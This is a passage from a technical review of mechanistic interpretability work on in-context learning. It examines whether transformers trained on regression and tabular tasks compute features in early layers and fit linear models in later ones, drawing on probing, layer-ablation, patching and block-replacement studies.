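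Changing the architecture would test more directly whether the split is necessary. One could train the same 12-layer network with MLPs only in its first six layers, forcing it to do most of its feature computation early. If its risk stayed near the optimum, the task would not require late MLPs. A second network with MLPs only in its last six layers would first have to copy or compare raw inputs using attention alone. If it did equally well, the order in which Guo and colleagues' networks seem to work would be one that training favors but the problem does not require.

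## How cleanly the two stages separate

A transformer with two fully separate stages would pass four tests:

- Order: the network finishes the features before it starts to fit the weights.
- Division of labour: the lower layers do no fitting, and the upper layers compute no features.
- Interface: the upper layers fit a linear model to any data in the right format, wherever the data come from.
- Independence under intervention: damage to one stage leaves the other working.

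A network can pass one test of separation and fail another. For example, it might finish computing the features well before it starts fitting the linear model, but still have upper layers that work only on the vectors its own lower layers produce.

Guo and colleagues state without qualification in their abstract that trained transformers show the expected division between lower and upper layers. In their results section, they write only that the separation "seems to be strong in certain runs", and they describe one of those runs.

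### The order of the stages

In the transformer trained on a four-layer map with 20 features and noise of 0.1, the features are ready at layer 5, the copies are ready at layer 6, and the last six layers do the fitting. This matches the hand-built network for a four-layer map, where layer 5 moves the finished features into place, layer 6 copies them, and layer 7 takes the first gradient step.

The match looks less impressive beside the other runs.

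| Feature map | Features most readable at x-tokens | Copies most readable at y-tokens | Fitting seems to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, two or three layers | layer 1, 3 or 4 | layers 5 to 6 | no layer named |
| Four layers | layer 5 | layer 6 | layer 7 |
| 8, 12 or 16 layers | layer 7 | no layer named | layer 8 |
| Entry-wise functions | within layers 1 to 2 | layers 4 to 6 | after the copying |
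| Three maps at once, three layers each | layer 3 | later than at x-tokens | layer 4 |

In every run, the features are most readable before the fitting seems to start, so every run passes the order test in a weak sense. But the copying stays at around layers 5 to 6 even when the features are ready much earlier. With a four-layer map, the features may be finished just before the copying only because they are hard enough to take that many layers to compute. We also have only one network per setting, so we can't tell how much the layers would shift with another random seed.

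The layer where fitting starts may depend on how many layers fitting needs rather than on when the features are ready. One could test this by training networks with 8 and 24 layers on the same feature map. If fitting always took up the last few layers, one could infer little from its starting layer about when the features are ready.

Guo and colleagues date the start of the fitting to layer 7 in the run with the four-layer feature map, so any earlier fall in the ridge probe's error is presumably small. The error falls steadily, which might suggest an earlier start, but a small early fall would not be evidence of linear fitting, because averaging the past labels could also produce it. The feature vectors of a four-layer map have a large common part, which accounts for about two thirds of their mean square. The labels within one prompt therefore also have a common part, and the average of the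 past labels estimates it. An attention head can compute this average in layer 1, before the network has any features or copies, and that alone could lower the probe error from 1 to about a third.

Fitting a linear model to the raw inputs could lower the error further, to about 0.2. The network needs nonlinear features only to get clearly below that level, so for the order test, the layer where the curve drops below 0.2 matters more than the layer where it begins to fall. The same is true of the network trained on three maps, where the ridge error starts to fall at layer 4. At that layer, the network may have begun to fit before it finished copying, or it may only have been averaging labels.

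### Maps deeper than the network

The maps with 8, 12 and 16 layers are hardest for a network that computes Φ one layer at a time, because the transformer has only 12 layers and needs some of them for the fitting. In all three cases, Guo and colleagues find that the features stop improving at about layer 7 and the fitting starts at layer 8.

The network cannot be computing these maps exactly, because GPT-2's MLPs use a smooth activation function, which can only approximate a leaky ReLU. Seven layers are also too few to approximate even the 8-layer map one layer at a time. But one MLP in the standard GPT-2 layout has 1,024 hidden units, about 50 times the width of the map, so it can approximate several map layers at once.

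There is also less to approximate than the depth suggests. The calculation that gave the probe baselines for shallow maps gives these errors for deep ones, again only roughly because the maps are 20 wide:

| Depth L of the map | Same constant for every input | Linear in x, with intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

A linear function of the input accounts for about 94% of the mean square of a 16-layer map, so a low probe error at layer 7 is weak evidence that the network has computed the map.

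Because the weights have variance 1, any part of the features that the network misses acts like extra label noise of the same size. A network that used only a linear function of x would have a risk of at least 0.07 on the 16-layer map, while the optimal risk after 40 examples is roughly 0.02. Since the transformers match the optimum on these maps, they must capture much of the nonlinear part. But an approximation that missed 1% of the features' mean square would add only 0.01 to the risk, which would be hard to see on a plot that starts at 1.

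The deep maps also leave no layer for copying after the features are computed and before the fitting starts. The attention part of layer 8 could copy the features, but then the fitting could not properly begin before layer 9. The network may instead copy the raw inputs early and compute the features at both tokens in parallel. Either way, the steps are closer together than in the four-layer run.

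### Division of labour at early and late examples

Probes for the three-layer map show that the lower layers compute the features about equally well at early and late examples, as they should if they use only the current input. The upper layers lose more of the feature information at the first four examples than at later ones, as expected if they use the features to fit the linear model.

However, Guo and colleagues fitted one probe to all 41 positions and separated early from late positions only when evaluating it, so the 37 later positions dominate the fit. If the upper layers store the features along different directions when there are few examples, the probe would miss features that are still there. Fitting a probe to only the first four positions would test this.

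Other results make the division less clean. The copies at the y-tokens are less accurate than the originals, and in one time-series network the same layer seems to collect past inputs and compute features from them. But neither result shows that the lower layers do any fitting. One could test for this by running ridge regression on the hidden states after each layer, outside the network and separately for each prompt. If the lower layers only compute features, this regression should do about as well as the whole transformer once the features are complete. If, with only a few examples, it did better than ridge regression on the true features, the lower layers must already have put label information into the hidden states.

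### Models for real tables

There seems to be no published replication of these runs. The closest evidence comes from tabular foundation models, which are transformers that take a table with labels on some rows and predict the labels of the others in a single forward pass. They learn in context, but their developers train them mostly on widely varied synthetic tables, so there is no single feature map to store. The early layers have to compute features that suit each table.

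*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines three of these models on 49 classification datasets. One of them, TabICLv2, has the two stages built in. A first network turns each row into one vector without using the labels. The model then adds the known labels and passes the rows through 12 transformer blocks. The full model is 86.4% accurate. A linear classifier fitted to the first network's row vectors reaches 81.2% without the 12 blocks, which contain about 95% of the parameters. The first stage evidently computes most of the useful features, and a simple method can do most of the fitting.

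TabPFNv2's architecture does not separate the two stages, since all 12 blocks mix information across rows and across columns. A linear classifier trained on its hidden states stays near chance through most blocks, then its accuracy jumps from 47% to 78% between blocks 8 and 9. The features may not be ready until then, but the classifier could also fail in earlier blocks where they are ready. It is trained on labelled rows, whose hidden states already contain their labels, and tested on unlabelled rows, which may store information differently.

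Two other studies suggest that this happens. *Early Stopping Tabular In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a separate output network for each layer of TabPFN. On 34 small datasets, predictions from layers as early as layer 5 matched the accuracy of the final layer. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds that the model computes the content of its answer early, and that later layers convert it into the form the output layer needs. It also finds no fixed encoding of the coefficients of the function that generated the data. If regression transformers also lack a fixed encoding, a single linear probe for the fitted weights might fail even in a network that computes them.

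In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) compared six tabular models on 49 binary classification tasks. They measured how much more similar the hidden states of two rows are when the rows belong to the same class. In models that keep features and labels in separate positions, this gap grows slightly earlier at the feature positions than at the label positions, which suggests that the models work on features first. However, the paper describes the overall process as gradual refinement with overlapping computations.

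A model trained to apply one layer repeatedly performs about as well as a six-layer model while using 20% of the parameters. The same weights must both compute the features and fit the linear model, so a network doesn't need specialised layers, at least for these tables. Layers might still specialise in a network trained with separate ones.

### Whether later layers accept other input

In the transplant experiment, the upper layers passed the interface test for one new kind of data, but only when a trained block first translated the data for them. The tabular models show how much can depend on that block.

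Biloš and colleagues disabled the last block of the network that produces TabICLv2's row vectors, and the full model's accuracy fell by 28 points. A new linear classifier fitted to the damaged row vectors still reached 75.2%, compared with only 55.5% for a classifier fitted before the damage. Most of the information about the classes had survived, but in a form that the later blocks could not use.

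They also described the last step of each model with a simple rule and swapped the rules between the models. TabPFNv2 acts much like a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention in block 9. TabICLv2 acts like a method that averages the vectors of each class and picks the class with the nearest average.

| Model | Full model | Weighted vote | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
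| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% |

Each rule works well on the model it describes and badly on the other. Biloš and colleagues stress that the rules describe how the models behave and may not be what they compute internally. Training still seems to have shaped each model's hidden states to be used in one particular way. The two stages may also separate less cleanly in regression, where no simple rule reproduced TabICLv2's predictions.

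### Removing and patching layers

Damaging the upper layers cannot affect the features, because later layers do not feed back into earlier ones. To test whether the stages are independent, researchers therefore have to damage the features and check whether the upper layers still fit the best linear model to what is left.

Suppose we erase the second feature at every token in the noise-free two-example problem. The examples then have feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the smallest weights that fit them as well as possible are (2, 0). The prediction should still be 6 for the input 3 but become 0 for the input −2. Upper layers that work only with intact features from this map would give other answers.

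Nobody seems to have published this experiment, or any other that removes, swaps or patches individual layers in a transformer trained on a fixed feature map. Even for tabular models, causal work is very recent. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a June 2026 workshop paper, describes itself as the first causal analysis of such a model, although Biloš and colleagues reported interventions a month earlier.

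In *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2025) skipped, swapped and repeated single layers on 15 binary classification tasks. In TabICL's prediction stage and in the first version of TabPFN, skipping an early layer did the most harm, while skipping a late one did almost none. TabPFNv2 depended on several of its middle layers. Repeating a layer usually did little harm and sometimes helped, which is consistent with the models improving their answers step by step.

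Removing one layer at a time can make a stage look less important than it is, because other layers may do similar work. Biloš and colleagues found that removing any one of TabICLv2's 12 prediction blocks lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, while forcing all 12 to spread their attention evenly over the rows lowered it by 29 points.

Their results for a third model, Mitra, suggest that findings from one training run may not hold for another. Replacing the first block with one that does nothing lowered performance by 15.8 points in an earlier version of the model and by 41.1 in the next. Replacing the second most important block lowered it by at most 2 points in the earlier version and by 19.6 in the later one. Biloš and colleagues attribute the difference to the training procedure. Similar differences in training could explain why the two stages separate strongly only in certain runs of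 feature-map transformers.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, develop a theory for a closely related case, linear regression in which the labels depend on the input only through a few fixed directions. This amounts to a linear feature map. But they analyse the formula for ridge regression, not a trained regression transformer. Their patching experiments, which copy part of a hidden state from one run of a network into another, use language models.

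Llama-3-8B received prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as country and capital, and answered 66.0% of the questions correctly with intact prompts and 40.0% with corrupted ones. Copying 73 of the 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state at layer 30 from the intact run raised accuracy on the corrupted prompts to 60.5%. Copying all the other dimensions had no effect. Patching whole hidden states recovered almost nothing up to layer 14 and most of the effect after layer 21.

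This is good evidence that a few directions carry the information required late in the computation. The experiment doesn't distinguish the inferred task from the answer, because Tang and colleagues chose the directions by how well they matched the output vectors of the correct answers. At layer 30 of 32, the patch may largely insert the answer. The experiment also has no counterpart to the feature stage, so it doesn't test how cleanly computing features separates from fitting.

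*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, October 2026) offers a method that would transfer better. It replaces runs of consecutive blocks with a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector). Cannistraci and Vogt tested eight tabular models on 171 datasets and measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Replacing half of the blocks lowered the median AUROC by at most 0.002. With only one block left, three of the models stayed within 0.007. Deleting the same blocks instead reduced most models to chance.

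Most of the models that stayed accurate with one block did so only when that block was the first. TabPFN-3 did about equally well with any block, and Cannistraci and Vogt attribute this to most of the important computation taking place in the encoders before its transformer blocks. Among the models that treat each row as one token, the largest average loss was 0.128, on a dataset whose labels follow a logical rule.

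Most blocks may do more than these results suggest, because Cannistraci and Vogt normally fit a new map for each table, using hidden states from the intact model after it has seen the labelled rows. The map can therefore encode what the model has learned about that table. In the two-example problem, once the examples are fixed, the prediction is 2 times the first feature minus the second. An affine map can replace the whole fitting stage for that prompt, however much computation the fitting took, but a prompt with different weights would need a different map. A map fitted to one intensive-care dataset did work almost as well on a second one, but the two datasets may require similar predictions.

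For the regression transformers, this possible flaw would be an advantage. One could keep the examples in a prompt the same, vary the new input several hundred times and, after each layer, fit an affine map from the hidden state at the new input's token to the network's final prediction. If the upper layers only fit a linear model to finished features, the map's error should drop almost to zero at the layer where the features are complete, well before the network has formed its prediction. If the network instead compares raw inputs and never computes readable features, the error would stay high until the prediction had formed.
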